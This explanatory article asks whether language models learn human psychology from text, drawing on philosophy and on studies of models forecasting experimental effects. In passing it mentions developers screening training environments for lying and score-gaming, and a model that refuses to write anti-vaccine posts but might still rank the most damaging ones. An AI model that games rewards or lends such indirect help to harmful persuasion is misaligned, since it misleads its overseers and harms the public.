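# Can an AI learn human psychology and geopolitics from text, and does that knowledge carry over to acting in the world?

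## What does it mean to learn about people from text?

A language model is a computer program trained to predict the next piece of a text, which enables it to write and answer questions. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models with further training. Most of a model's information about people comes from written text, such as novels, newspapers, court judgments, psychology textbooks and arguments on web forums. People already ask these models how voters will answer a survey question, how a colleague will take a blunt email and whether a government will back down in a dispute. Some also let the models write to strangers and spend money on their behalf. Researchers disagree about how well knowledge learned from text will carry over to these tasks, partly because they mean different things by "understanding people".

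### Guessing the next word

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the opening of a document, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The usual penalty for a prediction is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The penalty is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 2.3 when *p* is 0.1. Training repeats this process across a huge body of text to reduce the average penalty.

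Mostly that takes grammar and facts, but sometimes it takes more. Consider this story: Anna leaves her keys in the drawer and goes out for milk. While she is away, Ben puts the keys in his coat. Anna comes back, late for work, and goes to get her keys from the…

The keys are in the coat, and the coat is also the last place the story mentioned. But the next word is almost certainly "drawer", since Anna has no idea that Ben moved them. A model that keeps track only of the keys will bet on "coat" and pay for it. Nothing in the training procedure refers to beliefs, yet a model that somehow represents what Anna has and hasn't seen will get a lower penalty here and on a great many sentences like it. (It might also get this one right just from having met so many similar stories, which makes the ability hard to test.)

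Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), who work at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, give a richer example in *The Persona Selection Model*. In their story, Linda asks David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job, not knowing that he has been seeking the same job for months. A version of Claude trained only to predict text completed the story, ending it with David giving her a lukewarm reference. They argue that to write this ending, the program has to model what each character wants and what Linda doesn't know, much as a novelist would.

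### From text predictor to assistant

Developers call this first and longest stage of training pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model continues documents. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, as if the document were an exam paper. In post-training, developers make the model usable by training it further on example answers, human ratings of its replies, and task rewards, which are scores for succeeding at tasks such as writing a program that runs. According to Marks and colleagues, pretraining leaves the model able to write a vast range of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. They are unsure how complete that account is.

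No current assistant learns only from text. Anthropic's 2026 system card (a published test report) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists web pages, public and private datasets, and material generated by other models as training data, followed by post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution. Anthropic also has crowd workers choose between answers, and it reviewed the model's reinforcement-learning environments, the practice tasks that supply rewards, for lying and gaming of the score. The newer Fable 5.2 also reads detailed images, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

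OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. Some of the material came from earlier GPT models, some from people's use of products such as ChatGPT, and some from experienced professionals who produced examples of office work for training. OpenAI used part of the audio and video as transcripts and captions, so text made up slightly more of the training material than these totals suggest. Even the pretraining text isn't a plain sample of human writing. In its safety overview of the same model, OpenAI lists changes to the mix of pretraining data among the things that improved the model's behavior.

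The closest thing to a pure case of learning from text is a small family of models whose training text comes only from old books and papers. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. To teach it to converse without using modern chat data, they drew questions and answers from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and cookbooks. They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge its replies to improve how well it followed instructions, and its average score rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. They concede that this introduced modern habits, and an earlier, smaller talkie came out of the process answering in listicles.

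*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents a stricter attempt, TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters trained on no text later than 1913. Its conversational versions perform about as well as historical models that modern ones helped to tune. Neither model is good evidence about the limits of text, though, because both are small and scanning errors spoil much of their training data. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, training on raw machine-scanned pages gave 30% of the performance of training on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised that to 70%.

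### Four things that "understanding people" can mean

When someone says a model understands people, they may mean any of four abilities, and a model could have one without the others.

A model might predict a group's average, such as the share of a town that favours a new bypass, or how much more people give to a charity after reading one appeal instead of another. Errors about individuals tend to cancel out in an average, so the model can do well while being wrong about nearly everybody.

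Predicting one person's opinion is harder than predicting a group's. If 60% of a town favours a new bypass, a model that answers "60%" is exactly right about the town, but that figure makes "yes" only a slightly better guess than "no" for a particular resident. To do better, the model needs information about that resident, who may never have written it down.

People also talk about institutions and states as if they had minds. In *Toward a Large-scale Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology for Metacognition* (2005), Hobbs and Gordon treat General Motors as an agent whose goal is to sell cars and whose plan is to make and market them. They observe that an organisation's divisions often mirror its plan. Their book *A Formal Theory of Commonsense Psychology* (2017) includes the example of California's "appetite for litigation", which is a trait of the state and not of any particular Californian.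 This shorthand is useful, but it breaks down when a cabinet is split or when a leader decides alone and in secret. A forecaster can't make up for those failures by averaging over many similar states, because there aren't enough of them.

The fourth ability is acting on people to bring about a result, as a negotiator, a salesman or a good manager does. This requires intervention, which means choosing an action that changes what people do, whereas the other three abilities involve predicting what people will do if left alone.

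Written records contain much more about what people did than about what they would have done if someone had treated them differently. That can be enough to predict people's behavior but not to change it. Suppose a friend arrives twenty minutes late to every dinner. You can easily predict that he will arrive at 7:20 if you invite him for 7:00. To get him there at 7:00, you could tell him that dinner is at 6:40. If he is late because he thinks nobody sits down at the stated time, this will work, at least until he notices. If he is late because his shift across town ends at 6:30, he will still arrive at 7:20. His record of late arrivals would be the same in both cases, and so would your prediction, but the earlier invitation works only in the first.

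In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either talkie or GPT-5.5, a modern model, and to guess whether their assigned model would judge various morally contested situations good, bad or neither. Afterwards, those who talked with talkie were less inclined than the GPT-5.5 group to think the past was more moral than the present. So talkie changed some people's views, but no one has shown that it could predict people's views. Yakura and colleagues warn that a chat with talkie does not establish what people in 1930 believed. They add that the two models differ in many ways besides the cutoff date of their training text, so the date may not explain the result.

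### Earlier attempts

Much earlier, researchers tried to write this knowledge out by hand. Gordon collected 372 strategies that people use in ten fields, including warfare and artistic performance. Defining them took 988 distinct concepts, 635 of which concerned mental states and processes. Hobbs and Gordon then began defining such concepts in formal logic. In their theory of memory, every concept has a degree of accessibility. A person forgets a concept when its accessibility falls below a threshold, and recalling one concept makes associated ones easier to recall. Hobbs and Gordon also infer a stranger's goals from the groups he belongs to. For example, if you see an enemy soldier, you know that he wants to kill you. They said they wanted a logical account of everyday ideas about the mind, and that predicting real behaviour was a separate project.

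The trouble was the number of axioms needed. Dawson (2017), in *Everything a Computer Wanted to Know About Humans*, reports that the 2017 book holds 1,400 axioms and took fifteen years. Hobbs put the number a computer would need at around 10 million, which would take more than 100,000 years at that pace. He hoped that people would write the first 10,000 with care and that machines would learn the rest, but even the first 10,000 would have taken the pair about a century. Besides the axioms themselves, Gordon and Hobbs (2017), in *Formalizing Commonsense Psychology*, list the need for formal languages expressive enough to hold the facts and reasoning programs that can use them efficiently.

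Fast, McGrath and colleagues at Stanford (2016) used fiction instead. For *Augur*, they took 600,000 stories from Wattpad, a site for amateur writers, and had a program pick out phrases in which a person does something ("he opens the fridge"). The program counted how often each object appeared within fifty words of each activity and scored each pair by how far the count exceeded chance. The result linked 54,075 activities to 13,843 objects. Given a plate, a steak and broccoli, Augur ranks "eat food" among the most likely activities.

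Fast and colleagues tested Augur on one volunteer, who wore a camera for two hours while she walked, drove, shopped and ate. Augur detected 96% of the activities they had marked in the footage, and 71% of its detections were correct. This was a small test, and learning from fiction skewed some of Augur's predictions. For example, it gave hissing nearly all the weight when predicting what cats do. Fast and colleagues also sketched an application that uses predictions to influence behavior. When Augur predicts that you are about to pay for something, your device reads your bank balance aloud to encourage you to spend less. They did not test whether this reduces spending.

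Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison, at Georgia Tech, wanted to use stories to teach machines how to behave. In *Computational Narrative Intelligence*, Riedl (2016) argues that a culture's fiction shows its members acting on its values, often with their thoughts spelled out, whereas there is no user manual for humanity to scan into a computer. Their system, Quixote, learns from a set of stories which sequences of events are normal in a situation and converts them into rewards for a program that learns by trial and error. *Using Stories to Teach Human Values to Artificial Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that has to fetch a prescription as fast as possible. Robbing the pharmacy is quickest, but with Quixote's rewards the robot earns more by waiting in line and paying.

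Harrison and Riedl (2016) tested something more modest than learning from a culture's fiction. In *Learning From Stories*, they used stories commissioned from online crowd workers and tested the approach in a simulated bank robbery. They commissioned the stories because, as Riedl points out, writers leave out what readers already know, so a news report of a robbery includes what made it unusual and skips what all robberies have in common. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) raises a similar objection, that stories may not contain enough detail to describe something like driving a car. Fast and colleagues got nearly the opposite impression from Wattpad, where over enough pages ordinary events far outnumber dramatic ones, and characters do turn on the lights when they enter a room. These observations can both be true, since one writer may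 mention what another skips, so it matters a great deal how much text a program can process.

Language models replaced all of these systems because developers can pretrain them on trillions of tokens without having anyone write axioms, pick out verb phrases or commission stories about bank robberies.

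## Why might text be enough, and why might it not be?

Even trillions of tokens of text can't teach a model what it needs to know about people if the text doesn't contain it. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about whether text is enough before anyone could test it properly. Their arguments are still useful because they imply different predictions about where a model will go wrong.

### The predictor argument

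The best-known argument for text comes from *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. GPTs are OpenAI's language models. Yudkowsky argues that predicting a text can be much harder than writing it, so a program trained on human writing could become cleverer than the humans who wrote it. For example, you can easily multiply two large prime numbers and publish the product, followed by the primes, but a reader who has seen only the product must factor it to predict the primes. Scientists write up results they have already observed, but someone predicting the results section has to know how the experiment would turn out. A writer makes a slip of the pen without effort, but the predictor has to know him well enough to guess which slip he'll make.

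Applied to knowledge of people, the argument runs like this:

1. What people write depends on what they think, want and know, and on what is happening around them.
2. People with different thoughts will often continue the same conversation differently, so a program that can't tell them apart will predict badly.
3. To tell them apart in all the situations people write about, the program needs some model of the thoughts and circumstances behind the words.
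4. Training rewards every improvement in prediction, including improvements beyond what any human could manage.

The conclusion is that training on enough text pushes a program towards modelling people, and keeps pushing past the human level.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under Yudkowsky's essay that you can't infer much about a program from the theoretical difficulty of its task if the program is nowhere near perfect at it. Suppose a program plays rock-paper-scissors and can see its opponent's move in advance, but only in encrypted form. To play perfectly, it would have to break the encryption, which in a sense makes the game harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But it could win a third of its games by choosing at random.

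Another commenter, Ward A, observed that training counts every word equally. In "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of…", people care whether the model knows about Kenya, but the training penalty depends just as much on predicting "rainy". The same applies to knowledge of minds. Suppose one word in a thousand depends on what somebody believes, and a model learns to give those words a probability of 0.9 instead of 0.1. Its average penalty falls by only about 0.002. Training rewards this improvement, but the model may learn a great deal of grammar and trivia first.

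Christiano also asked whether a model forecasts better by directly predicting how a news story will end or by predicting what a person would write while reasoning about the ending step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. He expected each method to be better in some respects, since direct prediction can use patterns in news stories that models pick up and people miss.

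Jan Kulveit, who also works on AI safety, disputed Yudkowsky's claim that a GPT's task is harder than being a human. Kulveit argued that human brains also learn by predicting what they will sense next, and that the difficulty of that task has no upper limit either. For example, a physicist reading data from a particle collider would have to predict the collisions to predict what she will see. Kulveit thought models differ from people in the data they predict, how they are built and the resources they have. He also argued that a program with limited resources should learn the mistakes people make regularly and treat other mistakes as noise. According to a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky then defended a narrower claim, that being human isn't enough to do a GPT's task. The reviewer accepted that claim but thought the question was losing practical importance, since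 developers no longer train models on human text alone.

A commenter called titotal imagined a model that had learned chess from every human game and no computer games. It would predict what Magnus Carlsen would play, and Stockfish, a program built to win, would beat it easily. That is a serious defect if you want to win at chess, but not if you want to know what Carlsen will do. Tom Shlomi answered that many texts give the outcome before the events. If the training games named the winner first, you could write "White wins" at the top of a new game and get stronger moves than usual. That would be one way to use a predictor to choose actions, although titotal replied that it would still be matching patterns in human games.

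Another reader of the essay asked a question that none of these replies addresses, which is how anyone knows that text contains enough information to reconstruct the thoughts behind it. A CT scan can show a tumour but not which gene mutated, however skilled the radiologist is. The same problem arises with the friend who always arrives at 7:20. If his messages read the same whatever makes him late, a model could predict them perfectly without knowing the cause. Predicting text requires a model of people's thoughts only to the extent that those thoughts affect what they write.

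### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that a program trained only on text cannot learn what the text means. They imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and sending each other messages through an undersea cable. An extremely intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at spotting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

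The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it has no idea what "coconut" or "rope" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B often wrote that, and A may well be satisfied. Then a bear chases A, who has grabbed some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller say the octopus would fail here.

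The story relies on a definition of meaning as the relation between expressions and the intentions people use them to convey. On this definition, understanding someone means working out her intention from her words. Intentions concern things outside language, such as windows and bears. Text contains only the words, and nobody can learn a relation by seeing one side of it, so no amount of text will teach meaning.

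The answer depends on how meaning is defined. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) calls the proof convincing under some mainstream definitions of meaning but not all. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, separates referential meaning, which ties words to things, from inferential meaning, which is about what follows from what. Text contains much of the inferential kind. *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025) cites an argument by Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill that you can learn most of what a postage stamp is from its links to letters, payment and delivery, and that "justice" has no object to point at. Many words in psychology and politics are like "justice". To know what a grudge is, for example, you need to know about the old injury, the person who did it and what the holder will do given the chance.

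There is also some evidence that text reflects the structure of the things it describes. Models that have learned only from text recover much of the arrangement of colours, with orange between red and yellow. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), a simple linear mapping can line up the internal representations of a text model with those of a separate image model, closely enough to find the right visual concept from a word. This weakens the claim that text carries no information about what its words refer to. But if researchers need matched pairs of words and pictures to find the mapping, those pairs supply the link between words and things that the octopus lacks.

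*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024) notes that Bender and Koller's argument implicitly treats the octopus as a stand-in for a language model. But the octopus has read only two people's messages, while a language model has read what millions of people wrote about coconuts, sticks and bears. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a model from 2019, how to fend off a bear with sticks, it answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants give sensible advice. Bender and Koller had argued that more text wouldn't help, because people keep saying new things and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But a system could learn a rule instead, as people do when they add numbers they have never added before.

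Today's AI assistants don't refute the octopus argument, however, because they learn from pictures and human ratings as well as text. Bender and Koller accept that a model could learn some meaning from photographs, or from signs of whether a conversation succeeded. They also accept that it might learn some from computer code, if the code includes tests that pair a program's inputs with its outputs and the model can recognise those tests.

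Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, make the case in a form that doesn't depend on octopuses. (Earlier, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, had proved that in some languages even a perfect learner with unlimited text can't work out which expressions mean the same thing.) Let *M* be what a speaker means, *U* the words she utters and *C* the context, which is everything else that she and her listener share. Entropy, written *H*, measures uncertainty. It is zero when you know the answer and one bit for a fair coin toss. The uncertainty about her meaning that remains once you have her words is

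*H*(*M* | *U*) = *H*(*M* | *U*, *C*) + *I*(*M*; *C* | *U*)

The first term on the right is the doubt that would remain even for someone who was there. The second is the doubt that context would remove and the words alone cannot. If there are *N* possible meanings, the probability *p* of recovering the right one from the words obeys

*p* ≤ 1 − [*H*(*M* | *U*) − *H*₂(*p*)] / log(*N* − 1)

where *H*₂(*p*) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability *p*. The more the words leave open, the lower the ceiling. No learner can get past it, however much text it has read.

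Mandarin speakers often drop pronouns, so a line that amounts to "Have gum?" may mean "Do you have gum?" or "Does she have gum?" Cheng and Cotterell tried to identify the intended pronoun in 904,996 lines of Chinese television subtitles from the internal activity of six models. The pronoun was dropped in 20.3% of the lines. They put the ceiling on accuracy at about 93%. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if there is one and otherwise guesses "I" was right on 85% of all lines, but on only about a quarter of those with a dropped pronoun. None of the models did much better than this rule. All six were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, and Cheng and Cotterell think the best current models might get closer to the ceiling.

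The proof concerns a single utterance, though, and it counts the earlier conversation as context, which a model can normally read. If the previous line was "My breath is terrible after that garlic", the gum question is much easier to interpret. So the result limits what a model can infer from a few words, but gives no reason to think a whole transcript would be too little. It also suggests that when a model misjudges someone, telling it more about the situation may help where using a larger model wouldn't.

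### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, based *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) on the observation that people know more than they can tell. For example, you can recognize a friend's face in a crowd and see that she is upset without being able to list the signs you used. Text contains only what people managed to tell, so it seems that it must lack this knowledge.

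A model can learn some tacit knowledge from text, because knowledge that people can't explain can still affect what they write. English speakers say "a big red bus" and never "a red big bus". Few of them could state the rule, but anyone who reads enough English will pick it up. Similarly, an experienced moderator who senses that a discussion is about to turn nasty is reacting to the text, so a model can learn this from old discussions. But a nurse may sense that a patient looks wrong and write down only his blood pressure, and a model can't learn from those notes what the nurse noticed.

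Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is true. A witty man can make good jokes and spot bad ones without being able to give rules for either. Ryle argued that skill can't consist of consulting rules, because you can consult a rule well or badly, so you would need another rule for consulting the first one well, and so on forever. On this view, a model that had read every negotiating manual would know what the manuals contain but might still negotiate badly. But predicting text is closer to practice than to memorising manuals. A program that has predicted a million arguments line by line may know how arguments go even if it states the rules badly. It still hasn't argued with anyone and seen how they reacted, which is why some people think models lack practice with people.

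Then there is experience itself. In *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982), Frank Jackson imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned there every physical fact about colour vision. When she goes out and sees a ripe tomato, does she learn anything? Jackson said that she learns what it is like to see red, and concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. (He later changed his mind.)

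Even if Jackson's original argument about Mary was right, it gives no reason to doubt that text is enough for prediction. The physical facts she knows include everything that makes people say "how red!" and reach for the tomato, so she could already predict all of it. At the time, Jackson thought that the felt qualities of experience had no effect on the physical world. If so, knowing them couldn't improve anyone's predictions.

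Unlike Mary, a language model learns from an incomplete record, and experience might be an easy way to fill the gaps. *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, explains that you can predict what an angry friend will do by letting yourself get a little angry and noticing what you want to do. This works because you and your friend have the same kind of brain. A model has to work out anger from the outside. Experiments on perception and the body can help settle whether this makes its predictions much less accurate.

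The sociologist Harry Collins takes a position between these camps. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* (2004), he argued that the ability to talk like an expert falls between book knowledge and practical skill, and that people acquire it by spending time among experts. Collins acquired it himself over years among physicists who search for gravitational waves. He can discuss their field well enough to pass as one of them, but American Scientist reports that he can't do the experiments or the mathematics.

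On this view, a community's language depends on its members having bodies, but one member can learn the language without having the others' physical skills. In a 2007 exchange, *Interactional expertise and embodiment*, the philosopher Evan Selinger challenged Collins to show how something with no body could become fluent in any language. In a later paper of the same name, Collins (2016) argued that language is at least as important as bodily practice for understanding the world, and often more so. Today's models are fluent without bodies, which weakens Selinger's challenge.

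Collins doubts, however, that language models have access to the right conversations. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) describes a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a paper attacking their standard method. One said that its author knew how to write a scientific paper, but they all ignored the paper because they had never heard of the journal or the author, the style was slightly off, and it looked like a typical cranky attack on relativity. Collins and Thorne say physicists learn to make such judgements mostly by talking to each other in small groups that are closed to outsiders, including language models.

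Several of those clues appear in print, and Collins and Thorne admit that a model might reach similar judgements by counting who cites whom. But they add that a physicist has to recognise the rare odd idea that deserves a hearing, which such counts would hide. Their better example is an early gas laser. People who built one from the circuit diagram naturally put a heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser didn't work. People who had spent time with a successful group copied its habit of mounting the capacitor upside down above the electrode, which kept a crucial wire short. The importance of the wire's length became common knowledge, and part of the written record, only later.

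So the written record lags behind conversation. In politics the lag can last decades, because historians can't read what ministers said in private until the archives open. Developers now also train models on recorded speech, but very little of it can come from the conversations Collins has in mind.

### What the written record distorts

People write about a biased sample of what happens. Bender and Koller give the example that nearly all dogs have four legs, so people hardly ever mention it. Researchers call this reporting bias, and a program that only counted words would overestimate how common three-legged dogs are. Larger models seem to do more than count. *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (2022) found that the larger text-only models of the time matched people's judgements of the typical colours of objects better than smaller ones did. Current models are larger still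 and have also been trained on photographs, though photographs show an object's typical colour more readily than how most people behave when they are mildly annoyed.

News has the opposite fault of reporting the unusual too often. Suppose a thousand pairs of neighbours quarrel over hedges. Ten pairs go to court, and the rest stop speaking for a while. The local paper covers five of the court cases and one of the quiet feuds. Someone who knew about these disputes only from the paper would think that five in six end in court, when the true figure is one in a hundred. A model can correct for this if it has also read the court statistics or learned how editors choose stories. The correction is harder for quarrels between governments, because crises that officials quietly defused may leave no public trace.

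Fiction supplies some of the everyday detail that news omits, but it has its own conventions. A character who coughs in the first chapter will probably die by the last, and two characters who can't stand each other are likely to marry. Characters also explain their feelings in complete sentences when the plot requires it. A model that learns these conventions predicts novels correctly, but it would make mistakes if it applied them to real people.

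Finally, some people write far more than others. Someone who finds his kettle adequate doesn't review it. Physicists who reject relativity run their own journals, which outsiders can't tell from ordinary ones, so a program that judged how common an opinion is by how many pages support it would give them too much weight. But models don't always adopt a view because a lot has been written for it. Collins and Thorne asked 18 models, current in 2025, whether vaccines cause autism, and all of them rejected the idea, although people have written a great deal in its favour. Collins and Thorne attribute this to the settled scientific literature, to corrections by developers, or to both. Developers can correct models on a famous controversy, but nobody will do so for every subject on which people who write a lot disagree with people who don't.

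### What each view predicts

If Yudkowsky is right about what training pushes models towards, models that predict text better should also predict people better, including in studies and events that postdate their training. Eventually, they should predict people better than human experts do. It would count against his view if newer models kept getting better at predicting text but stopped getting better at predicting people.

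Bender and Koller's argument implies that a text-only model will be able to hold a conversation but will fail when it has to connect words to an unfamiliar situation. Adding pictures or feedback from people should then greatly improve its performance on such tasks. If a text-only model did just as well on them, it would be hard to say what the meaning it supposedly lacks would help it do.

On Cheng and Cotterell's account, how well a model predicts depends on the information it has about the particular case. Giving a model a long interview with someone should improve predictions about her far more than using a larger model given only her age and postcode.

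Collins's view implies that models will be good on subjects a community has written about for years, and poor on those its members have so far only discussed among themselves. In forecasting, they should then do well on elections, which produce many polls and much commentary, and badly on decisions that a few people make in private. Ryle's distinction suggests that a model may be able to say what a good mediator would do without being able to mediate. The thought experiment about Mary doesn't lead to a prediction by itself. But if people use their own feelings as a shortcut, models' mistakes should cluster around things like pain, hunger and embarrassment, which people can judge from having felt them.

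Reporting bias should skew a model's errors toward whatever people write about disproportionately often. A model that hasn't corrected for it will overestimate how common lawsuits, wars and strong opinions about household products are.

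## How well do models predict what groups of people think and do?

Researchers usually test this by describing an experiment to a model, asking it to predict how people will respond, and comparing its prediction with the actual responses. For a prominent test published in *Nature* in 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar, Luke Hewitt, Isaias Ghezae and Robb Willer collected 70 survey experiments on nationally representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants in total. All 70 were preregistered, meaning that the researchers filed their plans in advance, which makes it harder to drop disappointing results quietly.

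In a typical survey experiment, some participants read a message, others read a different one or none, and then everyone answers the same questions. The message's treatment effect is how much it changes the average answer. The 70 experiments produced 469 such effects.

### Simulating seventy experiments

According to *Der berechenbare Mensch* in the German newspaper taz, GPT-4 received each study's design and answer scales, along with profiles of invented participants that gave their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and political outlook. The model then answered as each participant might. Ashokkumar and colleagues compared the simulated answers across conditions to predict each treatment's effect. For example, if invented participants who read an appeal for a carbon tax rated the tax 58 out of 100 on average, and those who read nothing rated it 52, the predicted effect was 6 points.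 This prediction could be right even if the model overrated the tax's popularity by 10 points in both conditions.

GPT-4's predictions correlated strongly with the real effects. Correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that predictions and results lie exactly on a rising straight line. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) reanalysed the released data in *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?* and report a correlation of 0.81 for the 156 comparisons on which the original researchers had stated a hypothesis. Pooled forecasts by people were about as accurate as GPT-4's. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes that combining the two worked better than either alone, so people and GPT-4 must have made partly different mistakes.

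Models' ability to predict experimental results appeared quite suddenly, between GPT-3.5 and its successor, GPT-4. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts from both models and 119 human experts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. The correlation with the actual results was 0.87 for the experts' pooled forecasts, 0.89 for GPT-4's and 0.07 for GPT-3.5's.

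### The right order and the wrong size

GPT-4 overestimated the effects in the *Nature* study by a factor of about two, an error that a correlation can't show. Human forecasters did the same, according to taz.

Suppose a library tests four reminder letters, which raise the share of overdue books returned within a week by 1, 2, 3 and 6 percentage points. A model had predicted 2, 4, 6 and 12, double the real effect each time. The correlation between the predicted and actual effects is 1, so a librarian who uses the predictions to pick the best letter will choose correctly. But suppose a letter covers its postage only if it raises returns by at least 5 points. Two letters meet that threshold in the model's predictions, but one of them actually raises returns by only 3 points, so sending it would lose money.

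The model's errors are 1, 2, 3 and 6 points. Someone who predicted that every letter would have no effect would have made errors of the same size. So a model can rank everything perfectly and still have errors no smaller than those from always predicting zero.

Shao and colleagues found that GPT-4's average squared error was only 10% lower than that of a rule that always predicts no effect. When they rescaled the predictions for each study by a factor calculated from all the other studies, the error fell to 66% below that of the no-effect rule. GPT-4's predictions contained a good deal of information about the effects, but correcting their sizes required results from real people to show how much to shrink them.

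Predictions that double the true effect also cause problems when researchers use them to plan a study. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many participants, so a study planned around a doubled prediction would have a quarter of the participants it needs. If the study was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, its actual chance would be about 29%.

When effects are small, a model can often come close to the human result just by predicting no effect. Shao and colleagues counted how often GPT-4's prediction was demonstrably within 0.20 standard deviations of the human result. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average.) GPT-4 passed this test on 58 of the 156 comparisons, while always predicting zero passed on 72. But GPT-4 passed on 16 comparisons where predicting zero failed. A simulation that ignored the messages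 but was otherwise as noisy as GPT-4 would have done that on only one or two. So GPT-4's predictions did depend on what the messages said, though the total of 58 passes is poor evidence of it.

For some purposes, a model only needs to rank options in the right order. Ashokkumar and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley points out that a model might refuse to write such posts but still help someone choose the most damaging ones from a set.

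### Could the models have read the results?

If a study's results are in a model's training text, the model may recall them instead of predicting them, a problem researchers call contamination. To check for this, Ashokkumar and colleagues separately analyzed studies that had not been published or publicly posted by GPT-4's training cutoff, and the correlations remained high.

A stricter check is to have the model predict answers that don't exist yet, so it can't have recalled them. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* describes an experiment by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy, who had GPT-4 write two personality questionnaires, one based on the psychiatrists' diagnostic manual and the other on an astrology textbook. GPT-4 estimated the average answer to each question before the researchers gave the questionnaires to 600 people. Its estimates correlated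 with people's average answers at 0.71 for the psychiatric questions and 0.85 for the astrological ones. This is easier than predicting treatment effects, though, since you don't need to know much about people to guess that more of them will call themselves loyal than cruel.

A model can also recognise a study without recalling what it found. Shao and colleagues tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on a published experiment about climate attitudes. It recognised the experiment in all 20 attempts but never reproduced the published figure they asked for.

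The economist Eva Vivalt has done the most thorough screening so far for results the models might already have seen. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) uses the plans that researchers had filed for 36 studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose papers came out in 2026. Vivalt tested each model only on papers released after its cutoff, and searched seminars, abstracts, CVs and the press for earlier leaks. The models had no web access. When she asked them to report any result they remembered, they reported none for the studies she kept, but some for studies she had already excluded because of earlier disclosures, which suggests that asking them is of some use. She also removed up to half of the papers, starting with the most accurately forecast, in case these were the contaminated ones, and the models still beat her benchmark on the rest.

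### What newer models do

Vivalt gave each model the research plan and asked it to predict the size of each effect, rather than having it simulate participants. For one pricing experiment, she asked by how many percentage points the treatment would change a shop visitor's chance of buying something. Her sample contained 1,459 questions, and 862 of them, from 21 papers, were recent enough to test GPT-6 Astra. Half of Astra's errors were smaller than 0.053 standard deviations.

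The table gives the average squared error on those 862 questions, with each paper counting equally.

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict zero | 0.0400 |
| Predict the average effect in the other papers | 0.0348 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0299 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.0213 |

Without any rescaling, Astra's error was 47% lower than the zero rule's. When Vivalt fitted a line to forecasts and results, the slope was 0.86 for Astra and Opus 4.8 and 0.90 for Fable 5. A slope of 1 would mean the forecasts were on the right scale, so these forecasts are much better than ones that double the size of effects. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from better models, because Vivalt's studies differ from those in *Nature* and she asked the models for effect sizes directly.

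Newer models do better at this, as one would expect from Yudkowsky's argument, but apart from GPT-5.1 the models in the table perform similarly. Their scores are close partly because experiments with a limited number of participants give imprecise estimates, so even a perfect forecaster would miss the published figures. In the studies where Vivalt could estimate this noise, it made up nearly 40% of Astra's squared error.

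Astra and the other models also estimated the uncertainty of their forecasts fairly well. Vivalt asked them for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. The ranges from five of the six models contained it between 75% and 83% of the time, and those from GPT-5.1 did so 65% of the time. Forecasts with wider ranges generally had larger errors, so a researcher could use the ranges to decide which experiments are most worth running.

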